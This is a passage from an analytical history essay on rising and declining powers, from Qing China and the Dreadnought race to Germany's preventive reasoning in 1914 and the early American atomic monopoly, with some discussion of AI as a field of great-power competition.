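Divided command made matters worse. Li Hongzhang's northern fleet fought the Japanese navy largely alone, while the southern fleet, once the largest of China's four fleets, survived the war intact. In February 1895 the Chinese scuttled the Dingyuan in harbour. Japan captured the Pingyuan and used it in its navy until a mine sank it in 1904. Under the peace treaty China gave up Taiwan and paid an indemnity large enough to help Japan adopt the gold standard two years later.

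### Machines and the capacity to use them

The naval war only partly supports the lesson often drawn from it, that access to machines is not the same as the capacity to use them, because Japan's machines were also newer. Cotton mills offer a better comparison, since both countries relied heavily on British machinery. By 1910, according to figures cited by Juhász and colleagues, Japan's spinning mills produced 96% as much per unit of capital as Britain's, and its weaving mills produced 98% as much. The figures for China were 79% for spinning and 66% for weaving.

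Japan's main advantage in 1894 was a central government that could raise taxes, train officers and put the whole navy under one command. Industrial skill probably doesn't explain its victory, because the effect of the translated books on industry shows up only from about 1890, and Japan still bought most of its large warships abroad. Steam warships had spread to both countries, but Japan had gone much further in adopting them.

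Money and civil war also explain much of China's weakness. The Qing had frozen one of their main taxes in 1713 and spent heavily on suppressing the Taiping Rebellion. The rebellion also left provincial leaders with their own troops and revenue, which helps explain why China had regional fleets. Small Wars Journal puts more weight on "cultural inertia" and on the Empress Dowager Cixi, who dominated the court from 1861 to 1908 and limited reform. Japan was much smaller, had only a short civil war and could learn from China's defeat. With only two countries to compare and so many differences between them, it is hard to know how much Japanese-style institutions would have helped China. Some of the causes are also linked, since the defeat of 1842 contributed to the unrest behind the Taiping Rebellion.

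Some of the Meiji reforms may not have mattered either. Research that Juhász and colleagues cite found that most of them, including the constitution and the central bank, produced no significant response in financial markets. Investors reacted only to the land tax and the gold standard. But this evidence only shows how investors saw Japan's credit, and a reform could strengthen the army without changing their view.

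Historians also dispute the old view that China had stagnated for centuries. *Accounting for the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, 2021) dates the gap in living standards between Europe and Asia to the eighteenth century. *China's GDP* (Solar) found signs that Chinese incomes peaked around 1700, which would mean the empire had declined from a fairly recent high. If there was no such peak, Europe may have pulled ahead as early as the sixteenth century.

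Qing leaders had some reason for confidence, too. Xinmin Weekly (2020), a Shanghai magazine, describes how a British embassy in the 1790s offered to demonstrate its new weapons to Fukang'an, a general who had just won a campaign across the Himalayas. He replied that there was probably nothing remarkable about them. His recent victories were weak evidence of how his troops would do against an industrial power.

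### The memory of the Qing in Chinese AI policy

Chinese commentators sometimes link this history to AI and other new technologies. Leung's (2025) China Daily column, *China is well-placed for the Fourth and Fifth Industrial Revolutions*, blames the Qing's failure to understand the Industrial Revolution for the "century of humiliation", the period of foreign domination that Chinese nationalists date from the Opium War. Noema's *The Ancient Imagination Behind China's AI Ambition* similarly argues that China missed the earlier industrial revolutions, but "not this time."

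Chinese officials and their advisers tend to be less direct. In the People's Daily article *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Gao quotes President Xi Jinping's view that AI will decide whether China can seize the opportunities of a new industrial revolution. Jin Canrong, a scholar of international relations at Renmin University, argued in 2019 that Britain and the United States dominated the world because they had created the first three industrial revolutions. In his essay, published in translation by the Center for Strategic Translation as *The Uncertainty of the International Situation and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, he expects China and the United States to compete for the fourth, with AI as one of its main fields. Neither Gao nor Jin mentions the Opium War.

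Jin was explaining the official slogan "great changes unseen in a century". Late-Qing officials used a similar phrase about changes unseen in three thousand years, but the Center for Strategic Translation says the slogan refers mainly to the collapse of British hegemony after the First World War. In that comparison the United States is the declining hegemon and China the rising power, so the slogan expresses confidence as well as fear.

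The policy combines domestic production with wide use. At a meeting of China's top leaders in April 2025, Xi called for AI development that was self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications", in the translation by CSET (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* translates the first part as "self-reliance and self-strengthening". The Chinese phrase shares the word *ziqiang* with the name of the nineteenth-century movement. The word is common, so the reference may not be deliberate, but the focus on applications addresses the problem of owning machines without using them well.

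American analysts disagree about how the memory of the war shapes China's aims. The Hoover Institution describes it as a rallying cry for revenge. The US Army War College's *Key Themes in Sino-American History* describes Chinese governments drawing a more defensive lesson, that foreigners would use force to reach China's goods and markets. Xi's public position on AI is closer to the defensive view. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for openness and opposed control of AI by one country, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping calls for 'openness', opposes 'one country' rule in AI* (2026).

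Leaders who expect that missing a technological revolution would bring decades of subjection have a strong reason to take risks to keep up. In Levy's terms, they would foresee a large loss of power that would be hard to reverse. The economist Xu (2018) draws a more cautious lesson from the same history in *Understanding AI from Historical Lessons*, arguing that the harm from industrial revolutions has always come from people overestimating and abusing new technologies, and that some people already worship AI blindly.

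## Britain before 1914: how an industrial leader was overtaken

When Britain defeated China in 1842, it was the world's leading industrial country. By 1913 the United States manufactured more than twice as much as Britain, and Germany also manufactured slightly more. British governments raced Germany to build battleships but gave way to the United States in one dispute after another.

### Britain's falling share

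| Share of world manufacturing | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 31.8% | 14.0% |
| Germany | 13.2% | 15.7% |
| United States | 23.3% | 35.8% |

These figures come from Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization*. In another series, from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, Britain starts lower, at 22.9% in 1880, and falls to 18.5% in 1900. In that series the United States had passed Britain by 1900, but Germany had not.

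Britain declined only relative to its rivals. An index by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, reproduced by Macmillan, shows that manufacturing per head grew by about a third in Britain between 1880 and 1913, and more than tripled in both Germany and the United States. The average American still produced only about a tenth more than the average Briton in 1913, so most of the American lead in total output came from having more than twice as many people, which no British policy could have changed. But population doesn't explain why the United States also became more productive than Britain, or why Germany, despite its famous scientists, gained less.

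### Ding's theory of who gains from new technology

The usual explanation for such shifts is that a state rises by dominating new, fast-growing industries, which scholars call leading sectors. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, described this dominance as a near-monopoly on innovation in those sectors. Germany before 1914 looks like a good example. Broadberry (2007) traces the idea that Germany leapfrogged Britain to historians such as Alexander Gerschenkron and David Landes, who saw German modernisation as based on heavy industry.

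Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the advantage goes to the state that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, throughout its economy, even if another state invented it.

Ding's argument starts from how slowly such technologies pay off. In an interview for ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, he described how American factories switched to electricity. One central steam engine had driven all of a factory's machines through shafts and belts. Owners first used electric motors to drive groups of machines, and the large gains came only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. The dynamo took about four decades to raise productivity across the economy.

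Each industry has to make such changes for itself, which takes many ordinary engineers who understand the technology well enough to adapt it. Ding therefore thinks that how widely a country trains engineers matters more than how brilliant its best scientists are. A country with widespread training adopts the technology in more industries, its productivity grows faster for decades, and it can later use the extra wealth to build military and political strength.

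Ding tests this against three industrial revolutions. In the first, the leading-sector account attributes Britain's rise to cotton textiles, while Ding attributes it to the gradual spread of iron machinery through many industries. Britain had more people with a working knowledge of mechanics than France or the Netherlands, and many learned it at evening lectures. Some historians point to Britain's cheap coal. Ding replies that the Dutch also had cheap coal by the time iron machinery was spreading, yet made less use of it.

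Britain lost its lead during the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914. Germany dominated the world market for synthetic dyes, and the United States sent its best chemistry students to German universities. But the Americans were ahead in interchangeable manufacture, the use of machine tools to make parts so uniform that any one of them fits any copy of the product. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Schneider, Ding said that this method spread to sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. He gave part of the credit to the land-grant universities, which were founded with gifts of federal land and taught practical mechanical engineering all over the country.

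Even in chemistry, the Americans gained by applying the science widely. Schools such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a new discipline, chemical engineering, around general processes like crystallisation. Its graduates could work in petroleum or food preservation as easily as in dyes. According to Ding, the United States overtook Britain in total factor productivity (the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital), but Germany never did.

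That result depends on counting the whole economy. By 1913 German industry was more productive than British industry, but Germany's farms and services held down its overall productivity. Industry also matters most for making guns and ships. Germany fought Britain, France and Russia for more than three years without becoming the most productive economy, so a state can fall short of Ding's standard and still be strong enough to start a general war.

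In the third revolution, Japan took large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and semiconductor components. In the late 1980s a poll found more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet military threat. Japan reached about 90% of American productivity, then stalled in the 1990s. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy played a part but emphasises that Japanese businesses were slower to adopt computers. Japan set up centres of excellence at a few universities, while the more decentralised American system trained software engineers in large numbers and also drew on immigrants.

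Ding also compared how widely countries trained software engineers with how widely their people used computers, across a much larger group of countries. The two were correlated. This supports his claim that skills help a technology spread, but it doesn't test whether that spread shifts power between states. The causation could also run partly the other way, since a country with more computers needs more programmers.

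### What the reviewers dispute

The book's reviewers in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mostly accept that earlier scholars paid too much attention to invention. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen find the Japanese case especially useful because leading-sector theory predicts a power transition that never happened.

David Kang thinks there is a simpler reason for Japan's failure: it had too few people. He puts its population at about a third of America's, so each Japanese person would have had to produce three times as much as each American for the two economies to be the same size. Ding answers that the true proportion was about half, and that Japan's total output reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s. But the yen was unusually strong then, which inflates that figure. Kang's point also applies to Britain, which could have matched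 American productivity in 1913 and still had less than half of America's output.

Drezner mainly objects that the theory works only in retrospect. Nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until they have spread, and if the payoff takes decades, a power transition is under way long before any government would notice. In reply, Ding cites research by Sergio Petralia, who measures how general a technology is by counting the patent classes that use its vocabulary. That may help to identify the technology early, but it does little to change the incentives of politicians, who would be paying for benefits that arrive after they leave office.

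Wei and Solingen raise what may be the most serious problem, which is that Ding doesn't specify in advance which kinds of training work. He concedes this, noting that effective training has changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees. Without such a specification, an analyst could see which country adopted a technology most widely and conclude that its training must have been better. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and might drive its own spread. If AI systems can adapt AI to each industry, a shortage of engineers would matter much less than it did for electricity. Ding expects the old pattern to hold, and thinks the United States is better placed than China because, by his count, it has 159 universities that can train average AI engineers, compared with 29 in China.

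The theory suggests that a leader has little to gain from guarding its inventions, because how it uses them at home matters more. It also implies that most economic power transitions are slow, which in Fearon's model makes them less likely to cause war. Military technology can change the balance of power much faster.

### The Dreadnought

In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made every other battleship look out of date, including Britain's own. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually carried four and a mixture of smaller ones, so it could do far more damage at long range. Its steam turbines gave it a speed of 21 knots instead of about 18. It cost about £1.8 million, only slightly more than the British battleships designed just before it.

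Britain then had by far the largest fleet of older battleships. British critics, including the retired admiral Sir Frederick Richards, complained that the navy had in effect scrapped its own fleet at the height of its strength. Germany could never have caught up in older battleships, but Britain led by a single ship in the new type.

The government's defenders replied that other navies would have adopted the design anyway. An Italian engineer, Vittorio Cuniberti, had published a similar one in 1903. The United States had authorised two battleships with only heavy main guns in 1905, and Japan had begun one that it meant to arm the same way, though a shortage of guns forced a compromise. If Britain had waited, its existing fleet would still have become obsolete, and it would have had no head start in building the new ships.

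Moving first did give Britain a useful lead. Germany had to redesign its ships and did not complete its first dreadnought, the Nassau, until October 1909. By then Britain had at least seven dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster ships with similar guns but thinner armour). The change was also more expensive for Germany. The Nassau cost about 50% more than the previous German class, and Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal, its route between the Baltic and the North Sea, before such ships could pass through.

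Germany built large warships anyway. In 1908 it raised its rate to four a year, and in 1909 a panic in Britain over German shipbuilding led the government to order eight instead of the four it had first planned.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| First dreadnought completed | December 1906 | October 1909 |
| Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service, August 1914 | About 29 | About 18 |
| Annual naval budget before the race | About £31 million (1907–08) | About £11 million (1905) |
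| Annual naval budget in 1914 | More than £50 million | About £23 million |

Britain won the naval race, keeping a lead of about 60% in the new ships. From 1912 Germany gave priority to its army instead, partly because it feared Russia's growing strength. But winning had been very expensive for Britain, and relations with Germany had become much worse.

Historians still disagree about what the Admiralty was trying to achieve with the Dreadnought. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert have argued that Admiral Sir John Fisher, the ship's main sponsor, cared more about saving money and countering France and Russia than about Germany, and would have preferred to build only battlecruisers. Matthew Seligmann argues that the Admiralty was already worried about Germany. If Sumida and Lambert are right, the ship had its largest effect on the rivalry with Germany, which was not Fisher's main concern.

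The decision to build the Dreadnought looks sound if other navies were only a year or two from building all-big-gun ships, and the American and Japanese programmes suggest that they were. The stronger objection is to the timing. A leader with many older weapons benefits from each year that nobody makes them obsolete, so Britain might have done better to prepare a design in secret and build it only when a rival began. Waiting would have been less risky for Britain because it could build battleships faster than anyone else. But it would have had to spot the rival's ship early, and its three-year lead over Germany would probably have been shorter.

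### Horowitz's theory of military adoption

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether a military innovation spreads quickly or hardly at all depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

The money required depends on the unit price and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. If it does, as with most AI, armed forces can buy much of what they need without paying for all the research. The capacity to reorganise is harder to measure. Horowitz assesses it by how much a force spends on experiments, how broadly it defines its purpose, and how old it is, since older organisations tend to have more people with something to lose from change.

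| | Little reorganisation needed | Much reorganisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Spreads quickly to many states and groups | Spreads mainly to new or flexible groups (suicide bombing) |
| High cost | Spreads to states that can pay (nuclear weapons) | Spreads to very few states (aircraft carriers) |

A leader keeps its advantage longest when an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, but such an innovation is also the hardest for the leader to adopt. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. Over the next two decades the Royal Air Force controlled most of Britain's naval aircraft, and the navy thought of carriers mainly as support for battleships. By 1941 the United States and Japan were ahead in using carriers as the main striking force of a fleet. Britain had fallen behind in adopting its own invention, much as Ding would expect,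 although the obstacle here was organisation more than a lack of engineers.

By Horowitz's criteria, the dreadnought was expensive but required fairly little reorganisation from a navy that already operated battleships. This fits how quickly Germany, the United States and Japan adopted it. Smaller states could also buy dreadnoughts. Brazil ordered two from British shipyards and had the first in service in 1910, before France, Italy or Russia had any. They were some of the most powerful ships in the world, but Brazil's navy could not rely on them. Later that year, its sailors mutinied against flogging and aimed the ships' guns at Rio de Janeiro. The government gave in, then had parts of the guns removed so that the crews could not use them again.

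Horowitz also writes that states that can't match an innovation can ally with a state that has it, stay neutral, or look for a cheaper way to counter it. Germany turned to a cheaper counter during the First World War. Its battle fleet spent most of the war in harbour, but in spring 1917 its submarines sank so many merchant ships that British leaders feared defeat. A state that leads in one weapon may therefore still be vulnerable to another.

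### Giving way to the United States

Britain could concentrate its fleet against Germany partly because it had stopped preparing seriously for war with the United States. In 1895 the two countries came close to a confrontation over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. The Americans demanded that Britain submit the dispute to arbitration and claimed a right to intervene anywhere in the Americas. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, rejected both the demand and its legal basis. In December President Grover Cleveland asked Congress to fund a commission to decide where the border ran, and warned that the United States would resist any British attempt to take land beyond it.

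The American army had fewer than 30,000 men, and the navy had only a handful of modern battleships. Britain nevertheless agreed to arbitration in 1896, dropping its objection to the United States having a say in the matter. The tribunal eventually awarded Britain about nine tenths of the disputed land.

Britain then made more concessions to the United States. In 1901 it gave up a treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America, allowing the United States to build and fortify one alone. In 1903 the British judge on a tribunal sided with the Americans against Canada over the Alaskan border. Over the next few years Britain withdrew most of its warships and garrisons from the Americas.

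British leaders understood that their country was being overtaken. In a letter of 1902, Salisbury wrote that America was "bound to forge ahead" and that Britain might have kept it to a manageable size by intervening in the American Civil War. He added that a nation does not get two such chances. His reasoning resembles the case for preventive war, but he believed the opportunity had already passed.

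Political scientists disagree about why Britain accepted the change. Christopher Layne argued in 1994 that Britain gave way because it was overstretched. It had rivals in Europe, Africa and Asia, and in January 1896 the German emperor had publicly congratulated the Boers of southern Africa on defeating a British-led raid. John Owen, writing the same year, gave more weight to public opinion. Many people in Britain and the United States saw the other country as a fellow liberal state and thought war between them would be wrong.

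Layne's explanation fits the timing better, because Britain became conciliatory as its other problems grew, while the British and American political systems had changed little. But it doesn't fully explain why Britain conciliated the United States rather than Germany. Geography explains much of that choice. The German fleet was based a few hundred miles from the British coast, and Germany had designed it largely to put pressure on Britain, which imported most of its grain. The United States was an ocean away and wanted control of a region that Britain could safely leave. Shared language and politics probably made it easier for British leaders to believe that the Americans would seek nothing more.

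Several of Levy's conditions for a strong preventive motive were also missing. The shift was slow, with the American share of world manufacturing rising by about 12 percentage points in 43 years. Britain had no good prospect of winning a war, because it couldn't defend Canada's long land border. And because there were several great powers, the United States was a possible ally, which it became in 1917.

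Britain still faced the commitment problem. The United States never made a binding promise to stop asking for more, and after Venezuela it asked for the canal and the Alaskan border and got them. The declining state in Fearon's example fears this sequence, but Britain went through it and judged each loss less harmful than a war. Britain had spent the years before 1914 keeping Germany from matching its battle fleet, but in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it formally accepted an American fleet equal to its own.

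## Germany in 1914: war for fear of Russian growth

By 1913 Germany had overtaken Britain in manufacturing and had probably the best army in Europe. But its leaders expected Germany to be in a much weaker position by 1917, because Russia was expanding its army and building railways that would bring its troops to the German border sooner. In July 1914 they encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene, partly because they thought Germany could still win the war that would follow. The First World War is the strongest candidate for a great war begun by a state that feared decline, though historians disagree about how much that fear explains.

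### What German leaders saw

Russia's population grew from about 125 million in 1897 to about 165 million in 1914, when Germany had about 67 million people. Russian industry had been growing by at least 6% a year, but from a low base. In the series that shows Germany passing Britain, Russia had only 5.5% of world manufacturing in 1913, about a third of Germany's share.

Russia's military recovery from its defeat by Japan in 1905 worried Berlin more. Good harvests from 1909 refilled the treasury, and in 1910 Russia reorganised its army to mobilise faster. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) treats this as the most likely starting point of the land arms race. Germany passed large army laws in 1912 and 1913, and France lengthened conscript service from two years to three. On 7 July 1914 the Russian parliament gave final approval to a four-year expansion called the Great Programme.

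| | Peacetime army, 1914 | Army spending, 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 811,000 | £78.3 million |
| Austria-Hungary | 494,000 | £34.4 million |
| France | 850,000 | £44.2 million |
| Russia | 1,300,000 (1913) | £75.8 million |
| Russia, planned for 1917 | 1,885,000 | |

These figures come from 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*. French military reports put the Russian target lower, at 1.7 million. Russia also planned to have 8,358 quick-firing field guns, while Germany had 6,004 in 1914.

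The railways were a more direct threat than the extra men, because Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, so it planned to send most of its army through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks, and then move the troops east by train. In 1913 the Russian chief of staff promised his French counterpart that 800,000 men would be on the German border by the fifteenth day of mobilisation. France agreed to let Russia borrow 500 million francs a year in Paris on condition that Russia built a set of strategic railways within four years. By 1917 or 1918, according to Stevenson, these lines would have brought Russian divisions to the front up to 30% faster.

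Germany had the men and the wealth to respond, but its government struggled to raise the money. It had paid for the 1913 army law with a one-off wealth tax that needed Socialist votes. In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, asked to conscript every fit man, but parliament was unwilling to pay for another increase in the army. The decline that German leaders foresaw was therefore partly a failure of what Organski and Kugler call political capacity.

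### The generals' case for an early war

Moltke had argued for war well before the crisis of 1914. On 8 December 1912, Kaiser Wilhelm II met his military chiefs after learning that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. The diary of Admiral Müller, head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, records Moltke saying, "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better" (German History in Documents and Images, *The "War Council" (December 1912)*). Admiral Tirpitz wanted to wait eighteen months for the navy. Moltke replied that the army's position would only get worse, since Germany's rivals could afford to arm faster.

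Some historians see this meeting as the moment when Germany decided on war, but Müller wrote that it had "almost no results", and that Moltke had not gone on to propose an ultimatum to Russia or France. Three days later Germany withdrew its support for an Austrian attack on Serbia. In Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), the historian John Röhl attributes the withdrawal to the threat of British intervention.

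By spring 1914 the generals had a more specific argument. France had called up two new classes of conscripts at once to fill its enlarged army, so about two thirds of its soldiers were new. Moltke told the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that the German army was in a relatively strong position. On 20 May he urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring about a preventive war "as long as we still have a reasonable chance in the struggle". That month Moltke's deputy, Georg von Waldersee, also argued for what Levy calls prevention rather than pre-emption. He wrote that nobody was likely to attack Germany soon, but that Germany had no reason to avoid a conflict while its prospects were so good.

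Bethmann didn't yet agree. On 4 June he told the Bavarian envoy that he rejected a preventive strike because the war would bring down several thrones.

### From the assassination to the invasion of Belgium

On 28 June a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A week later Austria-Hungary asked Germany for support against Serbia. The Kaiser and Bethmann promised this support on 5 and 6 July, whatever Austria decided to do and even if Russia intervened. Historians call this promise the "blank cheque".

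Bethmann had restrained Austria during the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 2012, first published in 1969) uses the diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler, to explain why Bethmann took what Jarausch calls a calculated risk in 1914. Bethmann hoped that Austria would crush Serbia quickly and that Russia, without firm French support, would stay out. That would strengthen Austria and might break up the alliance against Germany. The generals thought Germany had a good chance of winning a war against Russia and France. Only a war that also included Britain seemed too dangerous.

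Because he feared Russia, he thought restraint was worse than either gamble. "The future belongs to Russia which grows and grows," he told Riezler. Austria was Germany's only reliable ally, and he thought it might turn to the Western powers if Germany held it back again. If Russia was willing to fight, he preferred to find out before it finished its railways.

This reasoning required speed, so Germany urged Austria-Hungary to strike while Europe was still shocked by the murder. Neither government wanted mediation. Austria-Hungary also had its own preventive motive. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* quotes its foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, arguing on 7 July for a "timely reckoning with Serbia", because Austria-Hungary would be unable to stop its enemies' progress later. Austria-Hungary wrote an ultimatum for Serbia to reject, but did not deliver it until 23 July, because its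 soldiers were on leave for the harvest and Berchtold wanted the French president to finish a visit to Russia first.

Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July. The next day Moltke's memorandum *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914) described to Bethmann how mobilisation would spread from Austria to Russia, Germany and France. Moltke warned that Germany's military position was getting worse "by the day" as its neighbours prepared. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

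That afternoon the Kaiser received a misleading report that Britain would keep France neutral, and he wanted to send the whole army east. HistoryNet describes how badly this shook Moltke. Since 1913 Germany had no longer prepared a separate plan for an offensive against Russia, so Moltke insisted on the attack in the west. Germany invaded Belgium on 4 August and Britain entered the war, the outcome Bethmann had considered too dangerous.

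### What historians dispute

Fritz Fischer, a historian at Hamburg, argued in 1961 that Germany had deliberately provoked the war to become a world power. He relied heavily on a programme of war aims that Bethmann approved in September 1914. It proposed to weaken France permanently, push Russia back from the German border and create an economic bloc under German leadership. Mombauer's *Guilt or Responsibility* reports that few historians accepted Fischer's whole argument, but that by the 1980s most agreed Germany was more responsible for the war than the other great powers.

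Dale Copeland agrees with Fischer that German leaders wanted the war but thinks they wanted it out of fear. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argues that they preferred a general war even to a settlement that would have given Austria most of what it asked for, because they believed only war could stop Russia's rise.

Other accounts spread the responsibility more widely. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark describes leaders in all the capitals taking risks without seeing where those risks led. Mombauer reports research showing that the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was willing to risk war for a diplomatic victory. Some scholars emphasise the alliances, and others emphasise military plans that left no time for diplomacy. Van Evera (1984) blames a widespread belief that attack was the best defence, which made even a short delay seem dangerous.

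The dates help to separate these explanations. Germany gave its blank cheque more than three weeks before any great power ordered general mobilisation. So military timetables can't explain why Berlin accepted the risk, though they can explain why the last few days went so fast and why a war over Serbia began with an invasion of Belgium.

The timing also suggests that fear mattered more than ambition. Germany's best opportunity for conquest was in 1905, when Russia was in no condition to fight and France would have been nearly alone, but Germany didn't take it. It went to war after Russia had recovered and while the German general staff was writing studies of Russia's growing power. The September programme is weaker evidence of motive, because Bethmann approved it five weeks into the war, when Germany seemed to be winning. Fear and ambition also overlap, since taking land from Russia would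 have made Germany both larger and safer.

It is harder to tell whether German leaders wanted a general war or only accepted the risk of one. On the night of 29 July, after Britain warned that it might not stay neutral, Bethmann asked Vienna to accept mediation. Copeland thinks he was only trying to make Russia look like the aggressor. Müller's diary entry for 1 August, which praises the government for making Germany appear the victim of an attack, gives this some support. Moltke undercut the request anyway by urging Austria to mobilise against Russia at once.

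But on 23 July, with no foreign audience to impress, Bethmann discussed with Riezler how Germany might reach an understanding with Russia if the crisis passed peacefully. That suggests he would have been satisfied with a diplomatic victory, whereas Moltke seems to have wanted the war itself.

According to 1914-1918-online's *Riezler, Kurt*, Riezler later rewrote some of his diary entries for July and August 1914. Geiss's *Weltherrschaft durch Hegemonie* (1972) used the same diaries to argue that Germany was seeking hegemony. But the evidence for a preventive motive doesn't depend on Riezler. In July 1914 the Saxon military attaché reported Moltke as saying that Germany would never again find such a favourable situation. In February 1918 Bethmann told the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He recalled the generals' claim that Germany could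 still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time.

### Was the forecast right?

The generals were right that the military balance was moving against Germany. Stevenson thinks Germany's advantage had shrunk by 1914, and Russia's Great Programme would have reduced it further. But Germany's economy was growing too, and its army budget was slightly larger than Russia's. Much of Russia's rapid military growth was a recovery from the collapse of 1905, so projecting it forward probably exaggerated the danger.

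Russia then did much worse in the war than one would expect from its numbers. In August 1914 a smaller German force destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg in East Prussia. Steinberg's *Warfare 1914-1918 (Russian Empire)* (2015) describes how a German offensive in May 1915 led to a long Russian retreat that shook the Tsar's regime. Russia badly damaged the Austro-Hungarian army in 1916, but revolution broke out the next year, and in March 1918 Russia made peace on German terms. Germany lost the war in the west, against France, Britain and the United States.

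The forecast may still have been right, since Russia might have been much stronger in 1917 after three more years of peace. But the Tsarist state had already come close to collapse in 1905, and French officers who admired its rearmament also reported corruption and incompetent generals. Russia did eventually become stronger than Germany, but under Soviet rule and after an industrial drive that nobody in 1914 could have predicted.

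Very little of the shift in power that Germany feared had happened when it acted. The Russian parliament approved the Great Programme a day after Germany completed its blank cheque to Austria-Hungary, and by the outbreak of war Russia had formed only one of the planned new army corps and a rifle brigade. German leaders were reacting to what they expected Russia to have in 1917, and the war made it impossible to find out whether they were right. They could at least count divisions and miles of track, whereas a government forecasting a rival's progress in AI would have nothing comparable to count.

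Germany's leaders also had to guess what Russia would do with its strength. Russia didn't want to start a war in 1914, according to 1914-1918-online, but because of the commitment problem it couldn't guarantee that it would still feel the same in 1917. Moltke went further and treated a future war as certain. This helps explain why he wanted to fight even though he expected the war to ruin Europe for decades and, as *Kriegsursachen und Kriegsausbruch 1914* (2020) notes, knew it wouldn't be short.

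This belief changes the result of the arithmetic based on Fearon's model. With a war cost of 6, fighting now was worth 0 and the declining state did better to wait. But suppose its leaders are sure that war will come next year, when their chance of winning will have fallen from 0.6 to 0.3. Waiting then brings them this year's yield of 1, followed by a war worth 3 − 6 = −3, or −2.7 at today's value. The total is −1.7, so war now looks better. The high cost no longer deters them, because they expect to bear it either way.

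Nuclear weapons would have made that reasoning much harder to accept, because Germany could have been destroyed even if it won. In 1914 Moltke could expect a catastrophe and still think victory would be much better than defeat. His deadline was the completion of Russia's railways, and he had some hope of success because Germany had a plan to beat France in six weeks.

Germany had not always gone to war when it expected to lose strength. Stevenson describes a similar arms race between 1887 and 1893 that ended in a fairly stable balance. In 1887 German generals, including Moltke's uncle, wanted to attack Russia before it grew stronger. Chancellor Bismarck refused because he did not accept that war was inevitable.

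## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too. Like Germany's leaders in 1914, they thought they would lose their military advantage. Some officers and officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the advantage lasted, but President Harry Truman refused. His government instead tried to control the spread of the weapon, first by treaty and then by secrecy, but both attempts failed.

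### A small arsenal

The monopoly was weaker than it looked, because the United States had few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, but in both, most of the stockpile's growth came in 1948 and 1949.

| Year | Official count | Gartner's series |
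|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

In early 1947 the American stockpile probably consisted of parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled or ready to use. Very few people knew this. FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon complained that only senior officers, the Atomic Energy Commissioners and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or 500.

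The United States also had difficulty delivering the bombs. The B-29 bomber could not fly from the United States to most Soviet cities and back. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how the first plan for a war with the Soviet Union therefore relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India. As late as 1948, only a few dozen B-29s had been modified to carry an atomic bomb.

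### What the bomb obtained from Stalin

Truman hoped the bomb would help him deal with Stalin, but according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, at first it did nearly the opposite. When the Allied foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, the Americans expected the Soviets to be more willing to compromise. But Stalin feared concessions would only invite more pressure, so he adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" and took a hard line on the postwar settlement.

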